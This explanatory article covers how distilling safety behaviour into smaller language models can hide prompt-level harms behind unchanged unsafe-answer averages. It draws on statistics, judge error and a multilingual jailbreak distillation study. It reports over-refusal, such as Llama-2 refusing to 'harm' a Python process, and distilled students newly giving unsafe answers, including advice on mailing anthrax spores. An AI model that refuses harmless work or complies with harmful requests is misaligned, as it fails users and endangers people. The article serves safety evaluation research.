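# Hidden per-example harms when safety behavior is distilled into smaller language models

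## Distillation, safety scores and what an average leaves out

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the student is small enough to run cheaply, sometimes on a user's own machine. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how developers also use distillation to merge several specialist models into one.

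Distillation can change how a model handles harmful requests. Sometimes a developer intends this, because they want a small model to refuse what a larger, safer one refuses, and sometimes it is a by-product of training on something unrelated. In both cases, the usual check is the overall share of harmful prompts that the student answers unsafely. Distillation can do harm even if this share doesn't rise, because answers to many prompts can become less safe while answers to enough others improve to offset them.

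### What the student learns from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Forms of distillation differ in how much of this information the teacher model passes to the student, and in which of the two writes the training text.

In response-based distillation, the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and the student learns to predict those answers token by token. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher's owner keeps the model's internals private. However, a single answer doesn't show how likely the teacher was to write something else.

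Logit-based distillation passes that on too (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Suppose that, after a borderline request, the teacher gives 60% to a token that opens a refusal, 35% to one that opens a cautious answer and 5% to one that opens full compliance. A response-based student sees whichever token the teacher happened to pick. A logit-based student trains toward all three numbers. If q(a|c) is the teacher's probability for token a after the text c, and π(a|c) is the student's, the loss at that point is

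−Σ q(a|c) log π(a|c), summed over all tokens a.

The cross-entropy loss equals the teacher's entropy, which training the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match. Developers often combine this loss with other training signals. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, gave half the weight to matching the teacher and half to predicting the reference answers in their data.

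Both forms share a weakness when the student trains on text it didn't write. In use, the student continues from its own words, and an early mistake can lead to a context that its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a coach grading each of a chess novice's own moves. It compares training on text from another source to watching a grandmaster, who makes superb moves in positions that the novice will rarely reach.

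The usual grade is the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes the student for favoring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The forward version, used in the formula above, penalizes it for neglecting tokens that the teacher favors. The grade depends on what the student has already written. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens where the reasoning went wrong but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. The method is now common. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, all large language models, as signs of a shift toward it.

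### From an answer to a score

A safety test starts with a list of harmful prompts. The model answers each one, and a judge labels the answer safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a keyword rule or, very often, another language model. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. Papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, sometimes even when the prompts are plain requests with no trickery.

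Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not always wash out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. Let α be the true unsafe-answer rate, TPR the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that a tester should expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

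A judge can be equally accurate on two equally unsafe systems and still give them different scores. Suppose both systems answer unsafely half the time. If the judge flags 90% of the first system's unsafe answers (TPR) and 30% of its safe ones (FPR), the measured unsafe rate is 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% for the second system, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the kind of error it makes. This matters for distillation because training on a teacher can change the style of a student's answers. If the judge misreads the new style, the score can show a false change in safety or hide a real one.

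The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates the difference with "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that reacts to the word "shoot" will refuse both. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which measured both errors in 21 openly available models, gives an example from Llama-2. Asked how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a computer program, the model declined to give advice on harming "any living being, including a Python process".

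How often a model refuses is a poor measure of its safety. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely (r = −0.032). That sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but individual results show that frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety. On OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that look risky, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still answered 11.70% of the harmful ones unsafely, while Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.80% and 0.16%.

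The same audit shows that unsafe-answer rates can depend on which model judges the answers. Its two judge models' scores correlated almost perfectly on over-refusal across the tested models (r = 0.990) but weakly on unsafe answers (r = 0.356). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe-answer rate on a hate-speech test at 0.11%, the other at 1.12%. Judges disagree most about answers that give partial help or open with a disclaimer, which are also the answers most likely to change label if a student's style shifts.

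### Pairing each prompt with itself

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 harmful prompts to the base student (the small model before distillation) and finds 50 unsafe answers. The distilled student also gives 50. The unsafe-answer rate is 5% both times, so the average effect, which is the change in that rate over all prompts, is zero.

A prompt-by-prompt comparison shows that 40 of the 50 unsafe answers after distillation were given to prompts that the base student had handled safely.

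| | Unsafe after distillation | Safe after distillation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Safe before | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 40 prompts that went from safe to unsafe are harmful flips, and the 40 that went from unsafe to safe are repairing flips. The fraction harmed is the number of harmful flips divided by the total number of prompts, which is 4% here. The average effect is the number of harmful flips minus the number of repairing flips, divided by 1,000. Here it is zero, the same as if no prompts had flipped.

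Medical researchers have used tables like this for decades. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, reproduce one for 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, before and after follow-up therapy. The number in complete response rose from 65 to 75, because 16 patients entered complete response and six lost it.

The standard test for such a table is McNemar's. It sets aside every case that stayed the same and works only with those that changed. If the treatment pushed equally in both directions, each changed case would be like a coin toss, and the two kinds of change should come out about even. With b harmful flips and c repairing flips, the statistic is

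(b − c)² / (b + c),

and large values are evidence of a net push one way. For the myeloma patients it is (16 − 6)² / 22, or about 4.5, which gives a p-value of 0.033: an imbalance at least that large would be fairly rare if the coin were fair. The 139 patients whose status did not change play no part.

McNemar's test suits language models well because two models can answer the same prompts. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) applied it to seven models, two at a time, to rank them by safety. But the test detects a difference between two rates. In the invented example, b and c are both 40, so the statistic is zero and the p-value is 1. A distilled student with no flips would get the same p-value (the formula is undefined in that case, and Fagerland and colleagues set p to 1 by convention). With 40 harmful flips and 20 repairing ones, the statistic would be 6.7 and the p-value about 0.01, although the number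 of newly unsafe answers would be the same. McNemar's test is therefore a good check on whether the average moved, but the number of prompts that got worse is given by b alone.

### How an average can miss a harm

In the simplest case, flips between safe and unsafe answers cancel out and leave the average unchanged. Something close to this happened in an experiment that did not involve distillation. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. They drew 49 answers per prompt under each setting. The average unsafe-answer rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. Yet as randomness rose, many prompts became less likely to get an unsafe answer, while others that had been practically risk-free acquired a small risk.

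In other cases the harm is concentrated in a group. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 prompts are in English and 100 in Swahili, and that the base student answers 5% of each unsafely, or 45 English prompts and 5 Swahili ones. After distillation the counts are 30 and 20. The total is still 50, but the English rate has fallen from 5% to 3.3% and the Swahili rate has risen from 5% to 20%. Because this harm follows a pattern, a tester who splits the results by language will find it. Rates of unsafe answers do differ between groups within a single model. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata answered 4.22% of hateful prompts unsafely overall on ToxiGen, a collection that covers many target groups, but 8.99% of those about mental disability. This result describes one model at one time, so it doesn't show whether any particular round of training widened the gap.

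Finally, the chosen test may not measure the harm at all. A student that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on a list of harmful prompts but would be useless. A test in English doesn't measure safety in Swahili. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, notes that a student may keep its teacher's style of refusal or overall safety score while losing resistance to jailbreaks or the ability to tell dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous. Testers can find flips that cancel out if they kept the answer to each prompt, and a group that got worse if the prompts are also labeled by group, but they need a different test to find a harm that the original one didn't measure.

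### Compared with what?

"Distillation made the model less safe" can mean at least three things, depending on whether the distilled student is compared with the base student, the teacher, or a student given ordinary fine-tuning. Budathoki and colleagues report results for all four models, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the student and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher. One of their tests was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. For models trained with the usual chat formatting, the unsafe-answer rates were 36.29% for the base student, 38.75% for the teacher, 40.99% for the distilled student, and 41.67% for a student fine-tuned on the same data without the teacher's probabilities.

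The distilled student is 4.70 points worse than the base student. This comparison measures what distillation did to the model, and harmful and repairing flips are counted between the same two models.

The distilled student is 2.24 points worse than its teacher. That gap measures how much of the teacher's behavior was lost in distillation, whereas comparing the student with its base version measures how distillation changed its safety. The teacher was less safe than the base student to begin with, so even perfect imitation would have raised the student's rate by about two and a half points. The two comparisons can also disagree on a single prompt. If the teacher answers safely and the distilled student does not, distillation has failed to pass on the safe behavior, but it has done no harm if the base student already answered unsafely. Wang wants distillation papers to report what students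 lose relative to their teachers, but accepts that some differences are improvements, as when a student drops its teacher's habit of over-refusing.

The distilled student scores 0.68 points better than the same student trained with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of about three prompts out of 440, which is too small to support a conclusion. The comparison does help separate the teacher's influence from the effect of further training in general. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as much damage, so the teacher's probabilities are unlikely to be the main cause in this case. Someone who saw only this comparison might conclude that distillation had made the model safer.

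Distillation can be compared to a treatment in a clinical trial, with each prompt as a patient. The base student's answer is the outcome without treatment, an unsafe answer is a bad outcome, and a harmful flip is a patient whom the treatment made worse. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a similar parallel for safety scores in general. A new drug with 65% survival after three years, against 40% under standard care, is not necessarily better, because it may have serious side effects, and over-refusal is such a side effect. A trial patient gets either the new drug or standard care, so nobody sees what the other would have done. A tester, however, can give the same prompt to both models and count the harmful flips. A reader who has only the two published averages can't count them, and is in much the same position as the trial statistician.

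## How many harmed prompts an unchanged average can hide

Two published averages limit how many prompts could have gotten worse, but they don't give the exact number. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible limits for experiments on people. In one example, a website runs an A/B test, showing some users its standard version and others a new one, and half of the users in each group click. The new version may have changed nobody's behavior, or it may have reversed everyone's, so that users click on the new version only if they would have ignored the old one. The data would look the same in both cases, and in any case between them.

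### One outcome per patient

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has two, one with the treatment and one without it. A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and the individual effect is the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it. It is +1 for someone the treatment helps, −1 for someone it harms, and 0 for everyone else.

A trial records only one of the two outcomes, because each person goes into one group. Randomization lets chance decide who gets the treatment, so the untreated group shows how the treated group would have done, on average, without it. But randomization doesn't show which pairs of outcomes occur in the same person, and a larger trial doesn't help. In another of Kallus's examples, each person's two outcomes are like independent tosses of a fair coin. The average effect is zero, but the treatment harms a quarter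 of the population.

### From two rates to a range

For a distilled model, let u0 be the unsafe-answer rate before distillation and u1 the rate after it. Let h be the fraction harmed and r the fraction repaired. The average effect is the difference between them:

u1 − u0 = h − r.

Since r can't be negative, h is at least u1 − u0, and h can't be negative either. Every harmful flip is an unsafe answer after distillation, so h can't be more than u1. Every harmful flip was also a safe answer before distillation, so h can't be more than 1 − u0. Therefore

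max(0, u1 − u0) ≤ h ≤ min(u1, 1 − u0).

Kallus proved that these limits are sharp, meaning every value between them is consistent with the two rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with an unsafe-answer rate of 5% before and after, the number of harmful flips could have been anywhere from 0 to 50, and it was actually 40.

In *Personal perils*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2018) discusses a trial of two ulcer drugs in more than 3,000 patients. Esomeprazole healed 92.1% and pantoprazole 87.3%. Esomeprazole may heal everyone whom pantoprazole would heal, plus another 4.8% of patients. Or switching from pantoprazole to esomeprazole might help 12.7% of patients and harm 7.9%, in which case every patient would heal on at least one of the drugs. The 4.8-point gap is the smallest possible share of patients who benefit from the better drug, though commentators often take such a gap to be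 the actual share.

For safety testing, the upper limit is often more useful than the lower one. It equals u1 as long as u0 and u1 add up to less than 100%. If a distilled student answers 2% of prompts unsafely, harmful flips make up at most 2% of the prompts, whatever the base student did.

But the cap applies to the whole list of prompts, so a small group can still do much worse. If 40 of 1,000 prompts are in Swahili, a 2% unsafe rate means 20 unsafe answers, and all 20 could be responses to Swahili prompts, which is half of that group. The cap also depends on the judge. If the judge misses half of the unsafe answers and flags no safe ones, a measured rate of 2% means the true rate, and therefore the true cap, is 4%.

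The other upper limit, 1 − u0, matters when outcomes were already bad. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a disease from which 21% of patients recover without treatment and 49% with it. The treatment could harm between 0% and 21% of patients, because only 21% would have recovered without it.

### Splitting the prompts into groups

A tester who knows the rates for separate groups of prompts can work out the limits on harmful flips within each group and add them up. In the earlier example with two languages, unsafe answers fell from 45 to 30 among 900 English prompts and rose from 5 to 20 among 100 Swahili ones. So between 0 and 30 of the English prompts and between 15 and 20 of the Swahili prompts were harmful flips. Adding these limits narrows the range for the whole list from 0–50 to 15–50, so the tester knows, without seeing any individual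 answer, that at least 15 prompts got worse answers.

The upper limit didn't move in that example. Dawid and Senn's analysis shows when each limit moves. The lower limit rises only if the average effect is harmful in some groups and beneficial in others. The upper limit falls only if u0 + u1 is above 100% in some groups and below 100% in others. Both conditions hold in the next invented example, which separates plain requests from jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of refusing).

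| | Prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 800 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Jailbreaks | 200 | 180 | 160 | 0 | 20 |
| Both, added up | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 60 |
| Without the split | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The split reduces the upper limit on harmed prompts from 200 to 60. Most of the unsafe answers after distillation are to jailbreak prompts, and only 20 of the jailbreak prompts got a safe answer before distillation.

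Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, publicly run counseling or privately run counseling, and recorded who found work within six months. Switching from private to public counseling had a slightly positive average effect. The lower limit on the fraction harmed was zero when calculated without information about the participants, but above zero with that information, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would therefore have found work with private counseling but not with public counseling. The allowance for sampling error is needed because chance makes the switch look harmful in some small groups, and the lower limit adds up apparent harms without subtracting apparent benefits.

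The method can show that a switch harms some people, but not which ones. Kallus suggests looking first at groups for whom the average effect is negative.

### Counting flips in a model test

The two limits meet, and give an exact answer, only if the outcome of at least one of the two treatments is certain within every group. This almost never happens with patients, but a tester can arrange it for a language model by setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero. The model then picks the most probable token each time, so it always or nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes such a model as a function from prompts to answers. A tester can learn what it would have answered to a different prompt by running it on that prompt, and what a different model would have answered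 by running that model.

Each prompt can then be its own group, with an unsafe-answer rate of 0 or 1 before and after. The lower and upper limits are both 1 for a prompt that went from safe to unsafe, and both 0 for any other prompt. Adding up either limit across all prompts gives the number of harmful flips.

Even an exact count depends on a yes-or-no label, which can make a general change look like a change in a few cases. Senn (2019) simulated 6,000 headaches in which paracetamol shortened every headache by about a quarter. Within two hours, 59% were over with paracetamol and 49% with a placebo. This difference could easily be misread as the drug helping only one headache in ten. Similarly, distillation could make all of a student's answers slightly more forthcoming, but only those near the judge's dividing line would change label.

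### When the answers are random

Developers often run models at higher temperatures, where the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and an unsafe answer on the next. Each prompt then has one probability of an unsafe answer before distillation and another after it. Beckers argues that running the model again is still the right method. Each run gives one possible answer, and many runs give an estimate of how likely each answer is.

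A single run of each model can make chance variation look like harm from distillation. Suppose that both students have a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 prompts unsafely, so distillation changed nothing. In one run of each, about 90 prompts will get a safe answer from the base student and an unsafe one from the distilled student, because the chance of that for each prompt is 90% times 10%, or 9%. About 90 others will change the other way. The counts could be the same if each student's answers were fixed and distillation had turned 90 prompts from always safe to always unsafe and another 90 the other way. A tester can tell the two cases apart by giving the distilled student the 90 newly unsafe prompts again. About nine will get an unsafe answer if distillation changed nothing, and all 90 will if the harm was real.

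Doctors can make the same mistake with patients. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, describes a trial in which 71 patients took two doses of a drug. Senn later identified the drug as formoterol, an asthma treatment, at 12 and 24 micrograms, and the response as a rise of at least 15% in the air a patient could force out in one second. Twenty patients responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and eight only to the lower one. It is very unlikely that anyone's lungs would respond to 12 micrograms but not to 24, so the higher dose was probably not worse for those eight patients. Senn's explanation is that the patients' breathing varied from one occasion to the next.

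A before-and-after difference in one patient has the same weakness. If a patient enters a trial with high blood pressure and later has a lower reading, the drug may have worked, or the patient's blood pressure may just have varied from day to day. An overall success rate doesn't show whether only some patients respond, either. Senn points out that a painkiller that works 60% of the time for every patient has the same success rate as one that works every time for 60% of patients.

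A trial needs several men and several women to find out whether an effect differs between the sexes. Likewise, it needs several observations of each individual under each treatment to find out whether the effect differs between individuals, as Liu, Senn and Howard (2025) explain in *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*. Researchers get these observations from repeated crossover trials, in which patients switch between treatments more than once, or from n-of-1 trials, which do the same with one patient at a time. To study headache treatments, Senn suggests treating four headaches per patient, two with paracetamol and two with a placebo. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* describes a trial that gives each patient four blood-pressure drugs in turn and then repeats two of them, to see whether a patient who did better on one drug does so again.

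Such trials are rare. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on psychiatry and chronic pain, notes that they can be too long, expensive or unethical to run, and that each treatment has to wear off before the next begins. These problems are minor with a language model, because a tester can start every run with no trace of the previous one, and most runs cost little.

A few runs per prompt are not enough, though. If each student has a 10% chance of answering a prompt unsafely, 20 runs of each leave a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points on the difference between their rates, and 100 runs leave about 4.2. Trials of single patients have the same problem. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, advises researchers to estimate the random variation from all the patients together, because each one supplies too few observations.

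With enough runs, a tester can estimate both probabilities for every prompt, but the number of flips still depends on how the tester pairs the random draws. If a prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer both before and after, independent runs produce a harmful flip 9% of the time. Other pairings could produce anything from 0% to 10%, which are Kallus's limits. One way to pair the draws is to give both models the same source of randomness. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions about which model was better. However, a flip count obtained this way partly reflects the choice of pairing.

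It is therefore better to count a prompt as harmed if its probability of an unsafe answer rose, and to report the size of the rise. The average rise over all prompts, counting zero for any prompt that did not get worse, doesn't depend on the pairing and equals Kallus's lower limit with each prompt as its own group.

### Whether the average is enough

Some statisticians think decisions shouldn't depend on the fraction harmed. Dawid and Senn call basing decisions on it "dangerously misguided". They would give each patient the treatment with the higher recovery rate among similar patients. Any other rule based on the same information leads to fewer recoveries, and they find it hard to see how that could be ethical. By the same reasoning, a developer should release whichever student gives fewer unsafe answers, regardless of how many prompts switched between safe and unsafe answers.

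This follows if harms and repairs are equal and interchangeable. Suppose that each repaired prompt is worth 1 and each harmed prompt costs w. The net benefit per prompt is r − wh, which the earlier equation turns into

(u0 − u1) − (w − 1)h.

If w is 1, the last term disappears and the two averages are enough to decide whether distillation is worthwhile. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, give a more general version of this condition. If harm weighs more than repair, the fraction harmed also matters. Suppose w is 2 and the unsafe-answer rate falls from 5% to 4%. Distillation is then worthwhile only if h is below 1%, but the averages are consistent with any h from 0% to 4%.

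Sarvet and Stensrud, who don't take sides, raise two difficulties with giving extra weight to harm. When the outcome is death, a policy that does this will in general let more people die. Also, nobody can check such a policy against the facts, because nobody sees both outcomes for one patient. The second difficulty largely disappears in a model test at temperature zero, since the tester sees both answers. The first remains, because a developer who puts extra weight on harmful flips may choose the model that gives more unsafe answers.

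Giving extra weight to harms can lead to absurd choices when outcomes are random. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who can switch from a game with a one-in-six chance of death to one with a one-in-seven chance. If the outcome of each game were already fixed, and the two were independent, switching would kill the player in 5 cases out of 42 and save them in 6. Someone who counts a killing as twice as bad as a failure to save would refuse to switch, even though the new game is safer. Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a choice between two snakebite antidotes. One fails for the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails for the seventh with an unrelated condition. The proportions are the same, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so reluctance to switch is easier to defend.

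A prompt can get a safe answer in one random run and an unsafe answer in another purely by chance. An increase in the probability of an unsafe answer is closer to a real harm. If harm deserves extra weight, that weight should go to the increase in probability.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving extra weight to harm. They prove that doing so satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that the preferences concern both potential outcomes and not only the one that happens. They also apply the roulette numbers to cash bail. With cash bail, 86% of defendants avoid rearrest before trial, against 83% of those released without it. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who declines to impose bail on those figures is not absurd,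 because harm done by the state may deserve more weight than harm it fails to prevent. The proof shows that such a preference can be consistent, but whether it is good depends on the case.

In safety testing, harms are often not equal and interchangeable, partly because they differ in severity. If a student stops writing a mild insult and starts giving instructions for a poison, the repairing flip and the harmful flip cancel out, and the average stays the same. But detecting this doesn't require counting flips. Dawid and Senn's rule already allows outcomes to have different values, and a score weighted by severity would show the student getting worse.

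The assumption also fails if all the failures affect the same users. In the two-language example, people who use the model in Swahili gain nothing from the repairs in English. Averages are again enough if the tester calculates them separately for each language. Following Dawid and Senn's rule would mean keeping the base student for Swahili and using the distilled one for English, giving a total of 35 unsafe answers instead of 50.

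So a tester can accept both objections and still use averages, as long as someone has scored the severity and labeled the groups. Often nobody has, and then the tester can use the list of harmful flips to decide which answers to read first. Change can also cause problems of its own. Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of a business that loses some customers and gains slightly more, but may still be worse off. Similarly, a company that has checked the base student on its own prompts has to find and fix every new failure, however many old ones have gone away.

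## Refusals from o1-mini taught to three smaller models

Safety training often works better in English than in other languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 answered 0.95% of harmful prompts unsafely in English but an average of 10.16% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Distillation looks like a possible remedy, because a safe model can write refusals in many languages for a smaller model to learn from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with three smaller models in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. In their main results, all three became less safe, although the change in Llama's average was small enough to be due to chance.

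### The experiment

The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered 28,190 harmful prompts from XSafety, a collection in ten languages, and each student learned to reproduce those answers. The distillation had to be response-based because OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the student's original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the original weight matrices, the new one is

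W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. The additions came to about 0.5% of each student's parameters.

The students were Meta's Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. All three were chat models that already refused most harmful prompts.

The test was MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. An invalid answer is garbled or irrelevant, or shows that the model didn't understand the prompt. Only four of the test languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) also appear in XSafety, so most of the test measured whether refusals carried over to languages outside the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts.

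### Results for the three students

The table gives unsafe-answer rates before and after distillation. The language groups reflect how much text each language has on the web. The high-resource group is English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese; the medium group is Arabic, Korean and Thai; and the low group is Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

| | All languages | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
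|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% → 13.9% | 8.6% → 9.2% | 10.2% → 13.8% | 20.2% → 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% → 21.6% | 2.9% → 16.9% | 5.6% → 24.2% | 7.2% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% → 8.3% | 2.7% → 4.4% | 6.1% → 7.9% | 8.0% → 14.1% |

Gemma got much worse in every group. Qwen worsened less overall, and most in the low-resource languages, where improvement was most needed.

To see how much these results depended on chance, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Gemma's unsafe-answer rate ranged from 18.8% to 21.6% over five runs and Qwen's from 8.2% to 8.9%, so each was above its base student's rate every time. The table shows one run of each student, which for Llama and Gemma happens to be the run with the highest rate.

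The damage to Gemma didn't depend on LoRA, since training all of its weights gave a rate of 19.8%. Larger students also got worse, with the rate rising from 3.17% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B, from 4.76% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B and from 6.86% to 7.71% for Qwen3-14B.

### Llama's average and what moved beneath it

Only the first of Llama's four runs ended with a higher unsafe-answer rate than the base student. In the table below, the invalid share is 100% minus the other two shares.

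| | Unsafe | Safe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base student | 12.5% | 77.3% | 10.2% |
| Run 1 | 13.9% | 79.2% | 6.9% |
| Run 2 | 11.9% | 71.2% | 16.9% |
| Run 3 | 11.7% | 71.3% | 17.0% |
| Run 4 | 12.0% | 71.8% | 16.2% |

The unsafe-answer rates of the four runs average 12.4%, almost exactly the base student's rate. (The paper prints the mean as 12.73%, apparently with two digits swapped.) Zhang and colleagues give a p-value of about 0.73 for the change. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the rate on one set of Llama's answers by about 1.9 points, more than the 1.4-point rise in run 1.

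The share of safe answers changed more, falling by about six points (170 to 190 prompts) in runs 2, 3 and 4, while the invalid share rose by six or seven points. The unsafe-answer rate doesn't reflect this kind of change because clear refusals and garbled replies both count as not unsafe. Zhang and colleagues call the drop in safe answers statistically significant. However, a simple t-test on the four runs gives a p-value of about 0.14, because run 1 went the other way and the sample is so small.

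An invalid answer to a harmful prompt is usually harmless, but it can make a model look safer than it is. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid. After distillation, that share fell by about 10%, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Qwen had seemed fairly safe in Swahili largely because it couldn't follow the prompts. The prompts that went from invalid to unsafe aren't strictly harmful flips, since the base student hadn't answered them safely, but the distilled model would be more useful to someone who wanted dangerous information in Swahili. A tester who labels answers as safe, unsafe or invalid therefore needs a three-by-three table comparing the labels before and after distillation to see these changes.

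Llama's results also varied by language. In run 1, the unsafe-answer rate fell by two or three points in Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. These drops amount to only five to ten prompts per language and could be due to chance. Arabic, Korean and Thai together account for about 34 of the 44 additional unsafe answers.

The rates for language groups also hide changes in individual languages. Llama's rate for the low-resource group rose by 0.2 points, but if Swahili and Javanese each improved by two or three points, Bengali must have gotten worse by roughly five to seven. Bengali was the only one of the three in the training data, so the refusals did not simply help most in the languages that o1-mini wrote them in.

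### How many of Llama's prompts got worse

Llama's unsafe-answer rate was 12.5% before distillation and 13.9% after run 1. Given only these two averages, the limits from the previous section put the share of prompts whose answers went from safe to unsafe anywhere from 1.4% to 13.9%, or about 44 to 438 of the 3,150 prompts. At the low end, distillation made 44 safe answers unsafe and no unsafe answers safe. At the high end, it made all 394 of the base student's unsafe answers safe and produced 438 new unsafe answers on other prompts.

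For Gemma, the same calculation gives 523 to 680 prompts. This range is proportionally much narrower because most of Gemma's unsafe answers after distillation must be new. In Llama's other three runs, where the rate fell slightly, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 370.

Splitting Llama's results by language slightly narrows the range for how many prompts became unsafe. Unsafe answers fell by about 20 to 40 in total across the four languages that improved. The overall total rose by 44, so unsafe answers must have risen by about 64 to 84 across the other six languages, and at least that many prompts became unsafe. Splitting by resource group would leave the lower limit at 44, because the unsafe rate rose in all three groups. Neither split lowers the upper limit, because the unsafe rates before and after add up to less than 100% in every language.

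These figures count both safe and invalid answers as "not unsafe". The base student gave about 320 invalid answers, and the whole net increase of 44 could have come from those prompts. The overall rates alone are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 438 strict harmful flips (safe to unsafe).

Zhang and colleagues report how many answers were safe, unsafe and invalid in each language, but they don't pair each prompt's label before distillation with its label afterward. Their worked examples also omit the base student's answers. One example is a question in Korean about sending anthrax by mail. The teacher refused in a few sentences, while the distilled Llama gave advice on handling the spores. The student failed to learn the teacher's refusal, but without the base student's answer, readers can't tell whether this was a harmful flip or a failure that existed before distillation.

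### One request in ten languages

MultiJail's 3,150 prompts consist of 315 English requests and their translations by native speakers into nine other languages. Deng and colleagues took 15 of the requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection by the AI company Anthropic. A model that answers a request unsafely in Thai may well do so in Korean too, because the request is the same.

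Deng and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show that failures do cluster in this way. Its unsafe-answer rate averaged 5.96% over the nine languages other than English. If failures in different languages were independent, the share of requests with an unsafe answer in at least one language would be about

1 − (1 − 0.0596)⁹ ≈ 42%.

The actual share was 27.3%. GPT-4's failures fell on fewer requests than independence would predict, and more of those requests failed in several languages.

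Statisticians measure the information lost to clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between two versions. A correlation of about 0.2 would roughly account for GPT-4's 27.3%. With ten versions, that gives a design effect of 2.8, so 3,150 prompts carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. The design effect for a before-and-after comparison could be higher or lower, because it depends on whether *changes* cluster, and totals for each language can't show that.

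Llama's 44 additional unsafe answers could be clustered in five requests that went wrong in nearly every language, or spread across 44 unrelated requests. The first case would suggest a narrow weakness that a developer could look for and fix. McNemar's test assumes that prompts are independent, so it would treat the two cases alike and understate the uncertainty in the first. A tester can avoid this by resampling whole requests, each with all ten of its versions.

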